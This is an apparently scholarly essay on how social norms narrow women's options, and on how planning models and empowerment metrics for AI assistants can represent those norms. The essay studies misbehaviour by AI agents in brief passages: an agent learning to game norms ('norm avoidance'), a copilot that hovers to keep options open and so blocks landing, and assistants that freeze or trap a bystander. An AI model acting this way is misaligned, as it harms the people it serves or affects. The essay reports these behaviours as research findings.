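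All seven questions are about what respondents themselves think, not what they expect of others, so despite its name the index doesn't measure social norms in Bicchieri's sense. The questions also leave out sanctions, although UNDP acknowledges that sanctions can make people follow norms they disagree with. In the village where neighbours might shun Mina only because they fear each other, everyone could answer all seven questions without bias, and she could still expect only 10 of her 12 combinations. Private opinions and expectations also differed in a real case, among the married men in Riyadh.

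UNDP finds that more bias on the index is correlated with more inequality between women and men. In the quarter of countries with the least bias, women spend about twice as much time as men on housework and care, and in the quarter with the most bias, more than six times as much. Gaps in education no longer explain much of the difference in incomes. In the 59 countries where women are better educated than men, the average income gap is still 39 per cent. These patterns are consistent with the view that norms hold women back, but inequality could also produce the bias, because people who have only ever met male executives may conclude that men are better at the job. A correlation between countries can't distinguish these explanations or show how much of the gap is due to fear of sanctions.

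### Who goes missing from the results

A woman who accepts a norm may not report it as a constraint. If she has never wanted to go to the market alone, she may tell an interviewer that nobody stops her. She may be right, or she may never have found out. The problem of adaptive preferences therefore affects survey data even before anyone interprets them. A country could appear to become freer because women had stopped trying to do what its norms forbid and so no longer reported being stopped.

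The Gender Social Norms Index counts the same woman as biased if she agrees that men should have more right to a job than women, just as it counts the men who would turn her away. In the 38 countries and territories with data for both periods, 83.0 per cent of women had at least one bias in the later period, compared with 86.5 per cent of men. So the permission question can miss her, while the UNDP index counts her among the people whose views hold women back. Neither shows whether she could take a job if she changed her mind.

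To find that out, interviewers could describe an imaginary woman who takes job C and ask respondents what her neighbours would do, then ask the neighbours the same question in private. People find it easier to talk about an imaginary woman than to complain about their own families. Respondents may guess wrongly about the neighbours, and the neighbours may not know how they would behave, but the answers would at least be about sanctions.

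Averages also hide differences between people in the same country. The OECD's 40 per cent counts women who live in certain countries. It includes a wealthy lawyer in the capital of a high-discrimination country, who may be able to ignore most of its norms, but excludes a girl in a low-discrimination country whose religious community would disown her for marrying an outsider.

Even a perfect survey of a single village would have this problem if researchers published only the average. Suppose two villages each have ten women with the same jobs and later lives to choose from as Mina. In the first, every woman has a one-in-ten chance of being shunned if she takes a condemned job, so each can expect 12 − 4 × 0.1 = 11.6 combinations. In the second, nine women have families who would protect them, so they can expect all 12, but the tenth is a poor widow whom the neighbours would certainly shun for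 taking such a job, which leaves her with 8. The average is 11.6 in both villages. Publishing the lowest count as well would distinguish them, because it is 11.6 in the first and 8 in the second.

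## Three ways to write a norm into a planning model

A survey can leave it vague whether job C counts as one of Mina's options. Someone who programs a computer to plan in her village has to decide, because the program needs to know what she can do and what would follow. Many such programs use a Markov decision process, which describes a decision problem in four parts:

- states, or the situations a person can be in, such as having job C while the village shuns her;
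- actions, or what she can do in each state, such as taking job A;
- transition probabilities, or how likely each action is to lead from one state to another;
- rewards, or numbers for how good each step is for her.

What happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The program looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward.

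A programmer can represent the village's norm by changing the actions, the rewards or the transition probabilities. Deletion removes jobs C and D from the list of actions. A penalty keeps them on the list but lowers the reward for taking them. A changed future leaves the reward for job C as it was, but half the time taking the job leads to a state in which Mina can get neither the loan nor the place in the family house.

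| Encoding | Combinations Mina can reach | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 6, all certain | 6 |
| Penalty | 12, all certain | 12 |
| Changed future | 12, four of them with probability one half | 10 |

A penalty may change what Mina chooses, but she can still reach everything she could reach if her village had no norm about jobs. The penalty makes job C less attractive, but if she takes it, the village still treats her like everybody else afterwards. Bicchieri's utility function works this way.

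Suppose job C is worth 60 units more to Mina than job A, and she loses 100 if the village shuns her. With a penalty of 50, job C is still ahead by 10. The changed-future model gives the same result, because her sanction cost is also 50. But the two models disagree if she plans to live on her own. Shunning would then take away nothing she was going to use, so job C is ahead by the full 60 in the changed-future model, but still by only 10 in the penalty model. If job C were worth only 30 more than job A, the penalty model would predict that she takes job A, even though she would lose nothing by being shunned.

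They also differ if a bank opens nearby. With a changed future, the programmer adds the bank and the program calculates that shunning now harms Mina less, whereas with a penalty, somebody has to guess a new number.

A penalty describes guilt better, since guilt doesn't rule out any combination. A breach can bring both guilt and shunning, so a good model may need both a penalty and a changed future. The penalty should then leave out the harm from shunning, which the changed future already includes.

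### Programs that rule breaches out

Researchers who build software agents have long distinguished deleting forbidden options from other ways of handling norms. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) call a norm "regimented" if the system prevents agents from breaking it, and "regulated" if agents can break it but may face consequences. They review designs for agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions, and find that most of these designs regiment norms. One filters out any action that would break a norm the agent has adopted, and another suppresses whole plans that contain a forbidden action.

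Deletion is still in use. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), a paper on reinsurance, treats norms and regulations as hard constraints on what agents may do, and also includes a penalty term for violations. Hard constraints suit a company that wants its software never to break a financial rule, but they describe people poorly. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) point out in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* that people don't always follow norms and often try to keep the penalties for breaking them low. They suggest that policymakers could use agents that behave this way to find weaknesses in a policy.

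Tummala and Inclezan extend an earlier planner with "safe" and "normal" modes, which never break a rule, and a "risky" mode, which ignores rules and looks for the shortest plan. In one example, a self-driving car can reach its destination by entering a closed street and then driving at either 45 or 65 miles per hour where the limit is 45. The risky mode rates these plans equally because they have the same number of steps. The extension adds penalty points for breaking rules. Both plans incur three points for the closed street, but the faster one incurs another three for speeding, so the planner ranks the slower one higher.

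### Programs that charge for breaches

A planner that uses penalties also needs to know which norms exist. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that learn this by watching others. Each agent assumes that everyone else mostly follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It then subtracts the expected cost of breaking those norms from its reward:

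R′ = R − Σ P(v) · C(v) · b(v)

Here R is the ordinary reward, P(v) is how likely the agent thinks it is that norm v holds, C(v) is how much the agent loses by breaking it, and b(v) is 1 if the agent's behaviour breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every norm the agent considers possible. If a newcomer to Mina's village is 80 per cent sure there is a norm against job C, and would lose 60 by breaking it, she deducts 48.

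When there are many possible norms, considering every set of them takes too long, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. In thresholding, the agent follows every norm whose probability exceeds a set level. The newcomer would treat the norm as certain if the level were 70 per cent and ignore it if the level were 90 per cent. In sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows that set for a while, and draws again. The newcomer would then disregard the norm about one time in five. Sampling helps agents explore a simulated world where they collect apples and clean a river, but a woman who tested her village's norms this way could lose her home.

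The cost C represents the agent's own motivation to follow norms it believes in, rather than anything others do to it. It therefore fits Tara's case better than Mina's, because Tara would feel guilty about taking job C even though nobody would mind.

Penalties also let a planner choose between norms when it can't follow them all. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that can suspend a norm at any step, but incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight each time. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are talking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting anyone get hurt. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, counting later breaches slightly less than earlier ones.

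In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and someone in the next room is on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. The robot could instead warn the person and leave the glass, but leaving the room dirty for ever carries a penalty of 100. There is an 80 per cent chance that the person will still be on the phone when the robot arrives, so interrupting adds an average penalty of about 4. The robot therefore interrupts the call.

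The person on the phone never gets annoyed and sends the robot away, because the weight of 5 replaces any reaction. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable and that their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

A more recent design, in Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines an agent that learns from rewards with advisers that argue about whether a norm applies in the situation. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the norms instead of behaving as its designer intended. People do something similar when they arrange their lives so that a norm never applies, as the Ik did by mending their roofs at night.

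### Programs in which others react

In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), a sanction changes what an agent can do next. The paper simulates a pandemic with 100 agents who can stay at home or go to a park, a café or a clinic. Healthy agents can force an infected agent they meet in public into quarantine. The infected agent loses a point of reward, and the program also moves it home for the next few steps, whatever it would otherwise have done.

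Some of the simulated societies used softer sanctions too. A "tell" was an explicit warning that the agent might face punishment, and a "hint" was a sign of disapproval such as coldness. Agents treated a tell as half as bad as a real sanction, and a hint as 30 per cent as bad. To keep the amount of information similar, Tzeng and colleagues replaced some of the sanctions with hints or tells.

| | No sanctions | Sanctions only | Sanctions and hints |
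|---|---|---|---|
| Infected agents who stayed at home | 61% | 96% | 99% |
| Vaccinated | 82% | 37% | 94% |
| Died | 41% | 20% | 2% |

Hints barely changed how many infected agents stayed at home, so the lower death rate probably owes more to vaccination. The agents also understood every hint and never deceived each other, whereas a villager may mistake a neighbour's bad mood for disapproval. Still, the simulation shows how a cold look can warn someone about what her neighbours may do later, which a plain penalty leaves out. Other people can learn from the look too. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) lets every player see who has punished whom, and compares this to gossip.

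*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a new test of language models, returns to treating a norm as a penalty. It puts a newcomer into a simulated community, such as a café, with one of 50 arbitrary hidden norms. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step, and a newcomer who breaks it also loses some reward, but the others don't refuse to serve it afterwards. After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5 finished its whole task without breaking the norm in 55.3 per cent of test runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. People scored 88 per cent, but that counts only the best human performance on each norm.

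Planners can also leave a norm out altogether. *NormAct* (2026) tested planners on everyday tasks without telling them the relevant norm. They reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 of 1,650 trials. A specific reminder raised compliance to 63.8 per cent.

### What compliance cannot reveal

Suppose an AI system watches Mina's village for a year and sees ten women take jobs A and B, and none take C or D. Deletion fits these observations, but so does a large enough penalty, a high enough risk of shunning, or a preference for jobs A and B. Each explanation predicts the same behaviour, but a woman has six combinations to choose from if the norm deletes jobs C and D, and twelve if she just prefers A or B. This is an identification problem, because even unlimited data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

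Researchers face the same problem in inferring constraints from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that methods for doing this usually assume the rewards are known, and that inferring both together is much more ambiguous. To use these methods in the village, we would first have to know how much each woman would like job C if nobody minded, which is a large part of what we were trying to find out.

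We can learn more from a breach. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any course of action that breaks a hard constraint has zero probability. If one woman took job C, that would therefore refute deletion, at least for her. But a breach can also have several explanations. Slavkovik distinguishes direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. The woman might be protesting against the norm, or the village might make an exception for widows.

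Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose a way to distinguish norms from personal desires. A norm applies to everyone in a place, while desires belong to individuals. If one diner in a foreign cafeteria carries his tray to the far end of the room, he may enjoy returning trays, but a norm is more likely if everyone does it.

Suppose we initially think a norm against job C is as likely as not. Each woman would avoid the job with probability 0.5 if there were no norm and 0.95 if there were one. After seeing one woman avoid it, we should put the probability of a norm at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. After seeing ten women avoid it, we should be more than 99 per cent sure. But this assumes that the women's tastes are independent. If job C is filthy work that 95 per cent of women would avoid anyway, seeing ten women avoid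 it is not evidence for or against a norm.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way by giving 200 Americans stories about a restaurant tray and a piece of litter. Participants thought a norm about returning trays was less likely after the person in the story left the tray behind, and more likely again after a bystander asked the person to return it.

The researchers compared three accounts of how people think norms work. Norms could change what people want, influence their actions directly, or do both. For the tray, the account in which norms only change what people want matched participants' conclusions best, with a correlation of 0.98. For the litter, the account with both routes did best, at 0.93. All three accounts reached at least 0.82 in both stories, so people's judgments don't clearly favour one. The direct route also covers both fear of what others will do and a bare sense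 that one ought to comply. This kind of inference could therefore show that Mina's village has a norm without showing whether to write it as a penalty or as a changed future.

Language models seem to neglect even the informative evidence. In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the norm as a ban on going near members of another group. It observed others doing this 173 times without punishment, but revised this view only after it was sanctioned itself. Compliance is often weak evidence of a norm, but that many unpunished breaches are strong evidence against one.

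To find out why Mina avoids job C, we would need to see her in different circumstances. The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last three predictions assume that she would otherwise prefer job C.

| Why she avoids job C | Would she take it if nobody could find out, or if shunning ended and she knew? | Would she take it for much higher pay? |
|---|---|---|
| She likes jobs A and B more | no | probably |
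| She would feel guilty (penalty) | no | probably |
| She fears shunning (changed future) | yes | probably |
| It is unthinkable to her (deletion) | no | no |

The experiments on labourers in Odisha, which varied privacy and pay, provided data of this kind. They suggest modelling the norm against undercutting wages as a change in what happens after a worker accepts lower pay. For the men who refused caste-linked tasks at every wage offered, they suggest something closer to removing the option from the model.

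Watching people after they move away could also help, but the women who leave a village may be those who cared least about its norms, and others may still care what relatives at home think, as the Pakistani father in Milan did. Guilt and liking remain hard to tell apart, since neither depends on who is watching. We could ask Mina whether she wishes the feeling would go away, or compare her with similar women from villages that have no norm about job C.

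Even then, there may be no fixed preference to discover. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences from memories, identity and social context, and criticises methods that infer stable preferences from behaviour. If Mina began to like job C after a year in the city, that wouldn't prove she had wanted it from the start.

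This matters a great deal for predicting what Mina will do, but less for counting her combinations. The count of ten depends on how likely her neighbours and family are to shun her if she takes job C, whatever she thinks of the job. A programmer can learn little about that from Mina's behaviour as long as she avoids the job, so getting the transition probabilities right requires studying her neighbours and family.

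## Measures of human empowerment for AI assistants

An AI assistant with a good model of Mina's neighbours still needs an aim. If its aim were to help her get what she wants, and it inferred her goals from her behaviour, it would probably conclude that she wants job A or B, since no woman in the village takes job C or D. It would then help her keep to the norm.

Some researchers propose assistants that widen a person's options without guessing which one she wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) argue that guessing fails when people act less rationally than the assistant assumes, or when their real goal is not among the candidates it considers. Even an assistant that guesses correctly has to decide how much to do itself. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry a person to the other end or clear a path, but only the second leaves her as the main actor. Heitzig and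 Potham add that people's goals change and that nobody can determine them from behaviour alone.

An assistant meant to empower people needs a way to tell whether it has widened someone's options. Du and colleagues imagine a person facing four closed doors, where door A is too small for her and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C gives her everything she could get from opening all four, so the assistant should count the different results she can bring about rather than the number of open doors.

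### Control measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring a person's control by treating her surroundings as a communication channel. She sends a message by acting, and an observer who sees only the resulting state of the world tries to work out what she did. Channel-capacity empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that her actions can carry about that state:

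E = max [ H(result) − H(result | plan) ]

- A plan is a sequence of actions that she fixes in advance.
- H(result) is the observer's uncertainty about the result before he knows her plan. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.
- H(result | plan) is the uncertainty that remains once he knows her plan.
- The maximum is over all the ways she could pick a plan at random.

If each of n plans is certain to lead to a different result, E is log₂ n. The random picking is only a device for the calculation, so E does not depend on what Mina wants or would ever do.

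Suppose a plan is Mina's choice of job, and the result is the job she then has. She has four plans with four different results, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits in a village with no norm about jobs, because any shunning comes after she has taken the job. An assistant that looked only this far ahead could not detect the norm.

If a plan covers both the job and the life she tries for a year later, and there is no shunning, her twelve plans lead to twelve different results, so her empowerment is log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. A 50% chance of shunning reduces it to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

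The nine is the sum of what each job contributes. Jobs A and B contribute three results each. If Mina takes job C, the best she can do is to try for each of the three lives one time in three. She then gets the loan one time in six, gets the place in the house one time in six, and ends up on her own four times in six, so the result has 1.25 bits of uncertainty. Knowing her plan would still leave 0.67 bits, because two of the three plans depend on whether the village shuns her. The difference is 0.58 bits, or log₂ 1.5, so job C contributes 1.5 effective results instead of three. Job D contributes the same, and 3 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 9.

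When the risk of shunning is one half, each condemned job contributes two expected combinations to Carter's count, for a total of ten. Channel capacity gives only nine effective results, because an observer who finds Mina living on her own can't tell whether she planned it. Both measures give eight if shunning is certain and twelve if it never happens. Reducing the risk from certainty to one half therefore adds two combinations to Carter's count but only one effective result, while removing the remaining risk adds two combinations and three effective results.

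Channel capacity also depends on which results we count as different. If we distinguish between Mina living on her own by choice and living on her own because she was shunned, her empowerment rises to 3.44 bits. It rises because the observer can now recognise the cases where her plan failed, even though nothing in her situation has improved.

### Experiments with empowering assistants

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation. A person on a grid tries to reach a goal, but blocks too heavy for her to move trap her in a corner or in the centre. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The researchers compared an assistant that increased her empowerment with assistants that inferred her goal from her movements, in 100 trials with random goals. The table shows how often she reached the goal and, in brackets, her average number of steps when she did.

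| What the assistant did | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inferred her goal from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no more evidence about where she wanted to go. An assistant would similarly lack evidence about what a woman wants if she has given up on a job because of a norm.

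Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot that could override their controls. Every copilot earned a reward for successful landings, and one version also earned a bonus for empowerment. Calculating channel capacity would have been too slow, so as a rough substitute the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each moment and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also felt more in control with the bonus, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

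When the bonus for preserving options was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented people from landing. Landing ends the game and removes every other option, so a copilot that only preserves options has a reason to avoid it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give a more serious example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*: a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, but people don't want an assistant that hinders them from having children.

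Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum in the formula with the information a person's actions carry when she behaves as she actually does, which they call effective empowerment. This is easier to estimate from data. Their assistant learns to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as an input, and receives a reward when including the action improves the prediction. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average by their own goals. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, which is implausible in a village where nearly everyone wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours.

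In the grid task with more blocks, their assistant did much better than Du and colleagues' assistant, which did worse than one that acted at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated partner. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 with the new method, 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The partner was a program that imitated human players, so the study doesn't show how real people would respond.

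Under the changed formula, a person's own compliance with norms lowers her score. We again treat Mina's whole plan as one action. If she takes only jobs A and B, and tries for each of the six resulting combinations equally often, her effective empowerment is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Ending the shunning would not change this value unless she began to behave differently. If she always takes job A and asks for the loan, her effective empowerment is zero, so a person with settled tastes would count as having no control even if she could do anything she liked.

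### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham avoid this result by asking what a person would do given each goal she might have. In their goal-based power metric, a goal is a set of states of the world that she might want. C(g) is the probability that she would attain goal g, under a human behaviour model that specifies what she would do if she had that goal and what other people would do. Her power in bits is

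I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. If she could attain any of k goals for certain, her power would be log₂ k.

The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1 so that a few reliable goals count for more than many unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If each choice instead leads to a coin toss between two different outcomes, she can attain any of four goals with probability one half. Each goal then counts as a quarter and the four add up to 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry: a person who fully decides which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits, and one who faces the same outcomes purely by chance has −log₂ k.

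Heitzig and Potham don't discuss a case like Mina's, so the values below are new calculations from their formula, with ζ = 2 and her twelve combinations as her possible goals. The full metric also discounts goals that take longer to attain and includes goals that concern the time before the end. The calculations here count only final outcomes as goals, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare their metric with channel capacity.

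Suppose the behaviour model predicts that Mina will take a condemned job whenever her goal requires it. She then attains eight goals for certain and four with probability 0.5 each. The squared probabilities sum to 8 + 4 × 0.25 = 9, so her power is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If the model predicts that she will never take a condemned job, she attains only six goals, and her power is 2.58 bits. If it predicts that she will take one in five times when her goal requires it, she attains six goals for certain, two with probability 0.2 each and four with probability 0.1 each. The sum is 6 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 6.12, which gives 2.61 bits.

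| Measure | Even chance of shunning | No shunning |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity, job only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Channel capacity, job and later life | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Goal-based, takes a condemned job whenever her goal requires it | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Goal-based, does so one time in five | 2.61 | 2.64 |
| Goal-based, never does so | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The goal-based metric and channel capacity both give 3.17 bits by coincidence. If the chance of shunning were one in ten, they would give 3.49 and 3.43 bits. With ζ = 1, if Mina were willing to take a condemned job, the sum would be ten, equal to the expected number of combinations in Carter's count. The goal-based metric therefore differs from Carter's count by giving less weight to unreliable combinations and by taking Mina's own behaviour into account.

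The woman's behaviour affects these numbers more than the village's does. Removing every risk of shunning adds 0.41 bits if she is willing to take a condemned job, and nothing if she never would. An assistant would therefore rate the same help very differently depending on which model of her behaviour its designers gave it.

### Where the norm enters

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper models a person's behaviour in two parts. With some probability she acts out of habit, and otherwise she deliberates, more often choosing actions that seem likely to attain her goal. Norms affect both her habits and her deliberation, which depends on what she expects other people to do. The assistant measures her power using its own expectations of what other people will do, even if hers differ. The 2026 paper takes the behaviour model as given and offers the 2025 model as an example.

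The 2025 model can represent the Mina who takes a condemned job one time in five if habit governs four-fifths of her decisions and always leads her to approved jobs. Her fear of the village is harder to represent. If her goal is to have job C and live on her own, being shunned takes away nothing that the goal includes, so if she deliberates perfectly she takes the job, however much she would miss her family. She also takes it if her goal is to have both job C and the loan, because taking the job gives her half a chance of getting both and refusing it gives her none. Fear of losing things outside the goal can stop her only if the designers write it into her habits or use broader goals. This is a serious gap, because people usually comply with norms to protect things other than the goal they are pursuing.

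Asha agrees with the norm, which raises a different problem. To calculate her power, the assistant must predict what she would do if her goal were to take job C. If her conviction would disappear along with her present goals, she would take the job and has 3.17 bits. If the conviction would remain and hold her back, she has 2.58 bits. The formula allows either assumption. If we keep convictions fixed, a village that indoctrinates its daughters lowers their measured power, an effect Carter's count could not capture. However, a contented nun would also lose measured power by taking her vows seriously.

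Heitzig and Potham say that in the assistant's model of the world, only the parameters for habits and beliefs about others depend much on what things mean to people. The rest of the model describes which actions lead to which states. So most of what the assistant knows about a norm depends on a few numbers that somebody has to supply or estimate. Mina's compliance is poor evidence for those numbers because so many explanations fit it.

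The list of goals can also distort the result. Every goal counts equally, so losing a place in the family house lowers Mina's power no more than losing the loan does. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some goals much more finely than others, and that people could manipulate it. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, but then the result depends on how the designers divide the world into states.

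The behaviour model has an advantage over channel capacity when a person has too many options. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes when they have more options, and the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person picks what serves her goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about six.

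### Would an empowering assistant follow norms?

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to follow norms that generally help people reach their goals. If most people expect each other to follow such a norm, they will plan around it, and an assistant that broke it would get in their way. In their 2025 example of people passing in the street, an assistant that expects everyone to keep to one side has a reason to keep to that side too. They say a simple channel-capacity assistant would ignore norms.

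The paper presents these claims as hypotheses without formal analysis. Its one experiment does not test them, because it simulated only one person and so had no social norms. The experiment put a robot and the person on a small grid, with a locked door between her and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without having a model of what she wanted. This is good evidence that the metric can produce helpful behaviour.

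The argument about useful norms seems right, but it depends on the assistant correctly predicting that people will follow the norm, and it doesn't cover norms like the one against job C, which mostly removes combinations. The claim about channel capacity is too strong. Shunning lowers Mina's channel capacity from 3.58 to 3.17 bits, so an assistant that maximised channel capacity would have a reason to avoid getting her shunned. Likewise, a robot that kept blocking pedestrians would reduce what they could achieve by walking. Channel capacity reflects a norm when other people's reactions change the results of an action, but it leaves out how the norm affects a person's own willingness to act.

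Baddam and others go further in a 2025 paper cited by Yang and colleagues. Its title calls human empowerment "a pillar of socially conscious navigation". The claim is plausible for a robot that has to leave people room to move, but less plausible for manners that protect something else. A robot that rolled between two people talking would be rude, but it would hardly change where either of them could go.

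### Whose power counts for most

An assistant that serves a whole village has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham's metric for a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers everyone and ξ (xi) is greater than zero. With ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by her effective number of goals, and the assistant tries to keep the sum small. People with few options therefore add most to it. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises P, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up with less than the other had.

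If Mina has nine effective goals, she adds 1/9 to the sum. Ending the shunning would give her twelve and reduce this to 1/12, an improvement of 1/36. A rich man with 36 effective goals adds only 1/36, so no increase in his power could improve the sum by more than ending the shunning would.

The formula protects a person's last choice even more strongly. Someone who can choose between two goals adds ½ to the total, and if she loses one of them she adds 1. Another person with two goals could offset that loss only by becoming infinitely powerful. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven such people would not offset the loss. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their requirements may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

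However, a more equal village doesn't always score better on the metric. The two villages discussed earlier both average 11.6 combinations, but in the equal one all ten women run a one-in-ten risk of shunning, while in the other only a poor widow faces shunning, and hers is certain. If all the women are willing to take condemned jobs, the sum with ξ = 1 is 0.890 in the equal village and 0.875 in the other. A lower sum is better, so the village that reliably excludes the widow ranks higher. This happens because the preference for reliable goals lowers the score of all ten women in the equal village, which outweighs the widow's loss in the other. With ξ = 3, the equal village ranks higher.

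### People the assistant doesn't serve

Most experiments on empowerment involve one assistant and one person, so they can't show whether helping that person harms anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. The assistant shares a five-by-five grid with a user it helps and a bystander it doesn't, both of whom keep moving towards new goals. Boxes and walls block some of the squares. The paper measures how much information the bystander's actions carry about the state of the grid three steps later. The bystander counts as disempowered if this is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

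The experiment used 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Each kind was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
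| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of aim made a significant difference only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so there was less to gain from freezing anyone.

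None of the assistants had any aim concerning the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Theorists who deny that omissions can make anyone unfree would say the assistant merely failed to help. The percentages therefore include both harm and neglect, and they measure how often bystanders lost power but not how much.

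The same can happen through ordinary favours in a village. If an assistant helped Mina's aunts rent out their spare room, the aunts would gain money, but Mina might lose the room she was counting on. Nobody would have meant to punish her, and the assistant would have recorded only the aunts' gain.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user attained fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say it is not established whom an assistant should put first. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whichever person had less power, so an assistant owned by a prosperous family might spend much of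 its time helping a shunned neighbour.

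## Helping people under oppressive norms: entrenchment and recklessness

An AI assistant that puts Mina first still has to decide how to help her. It could find her a third approved job or a third condemned one. Or it could make the village less likely to shun her, perhaps by finding other women willing to start job C with her.

Help for people under oppressive norms can go wrong in two opposite ways. Entrenchment means treating a changeable norm as fixed, so that the help never weakens it. Recklessness means ignoring the sanctions for breaking a norm, so that the help leads people into harm.

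Both errors can occur with Heitzig and Potham's goal-based metric, which counts the goals a person could attain and gives less weight to those they can't attain reliably. They don't discuss this choice, so the figures here are new calculations from their formula, with the exponent ζ set to 2. Mina starts with six effective goals if the assistant assumes she never breaks the norm, twelve if it ignores sanctions, and nine if it models sanctions and expects her to take a condemned job whenever her goal requires it. The table shows each assistant's estimate of the power Mina would gain, in bits.

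| Help | Assumes she never breaks the norm | Ignores sanctions | Models sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an approved job | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Add a condemned job | 0 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Cut the chance of shunning from 50% to 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The first assistant would look only for approved jobs. The second has no reason to prefer one kind of job to the other, so Mina could lose her home over a job the village condemns when an approved one would have suited her just as well. Neither sees any point in making the village more tolerant, because the first expects Mina never to do anything the village would punish, and the second expects the village never to punish her.

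Even the accurate assistant ranks the approved job first when the village condemns two jobs. The approved job adds 3 effective goals, a condemned job adds 1.5, and cutting the risk adds 1.12 for each job the village condemns, or 2.24 in total. If the village condemned three jobs, cutting the risk would add 3.36 effective goals and rank first. If it condemned eight jobs out of ten, cutting the risk would add 0.58 bits and another approved job only 0.22.

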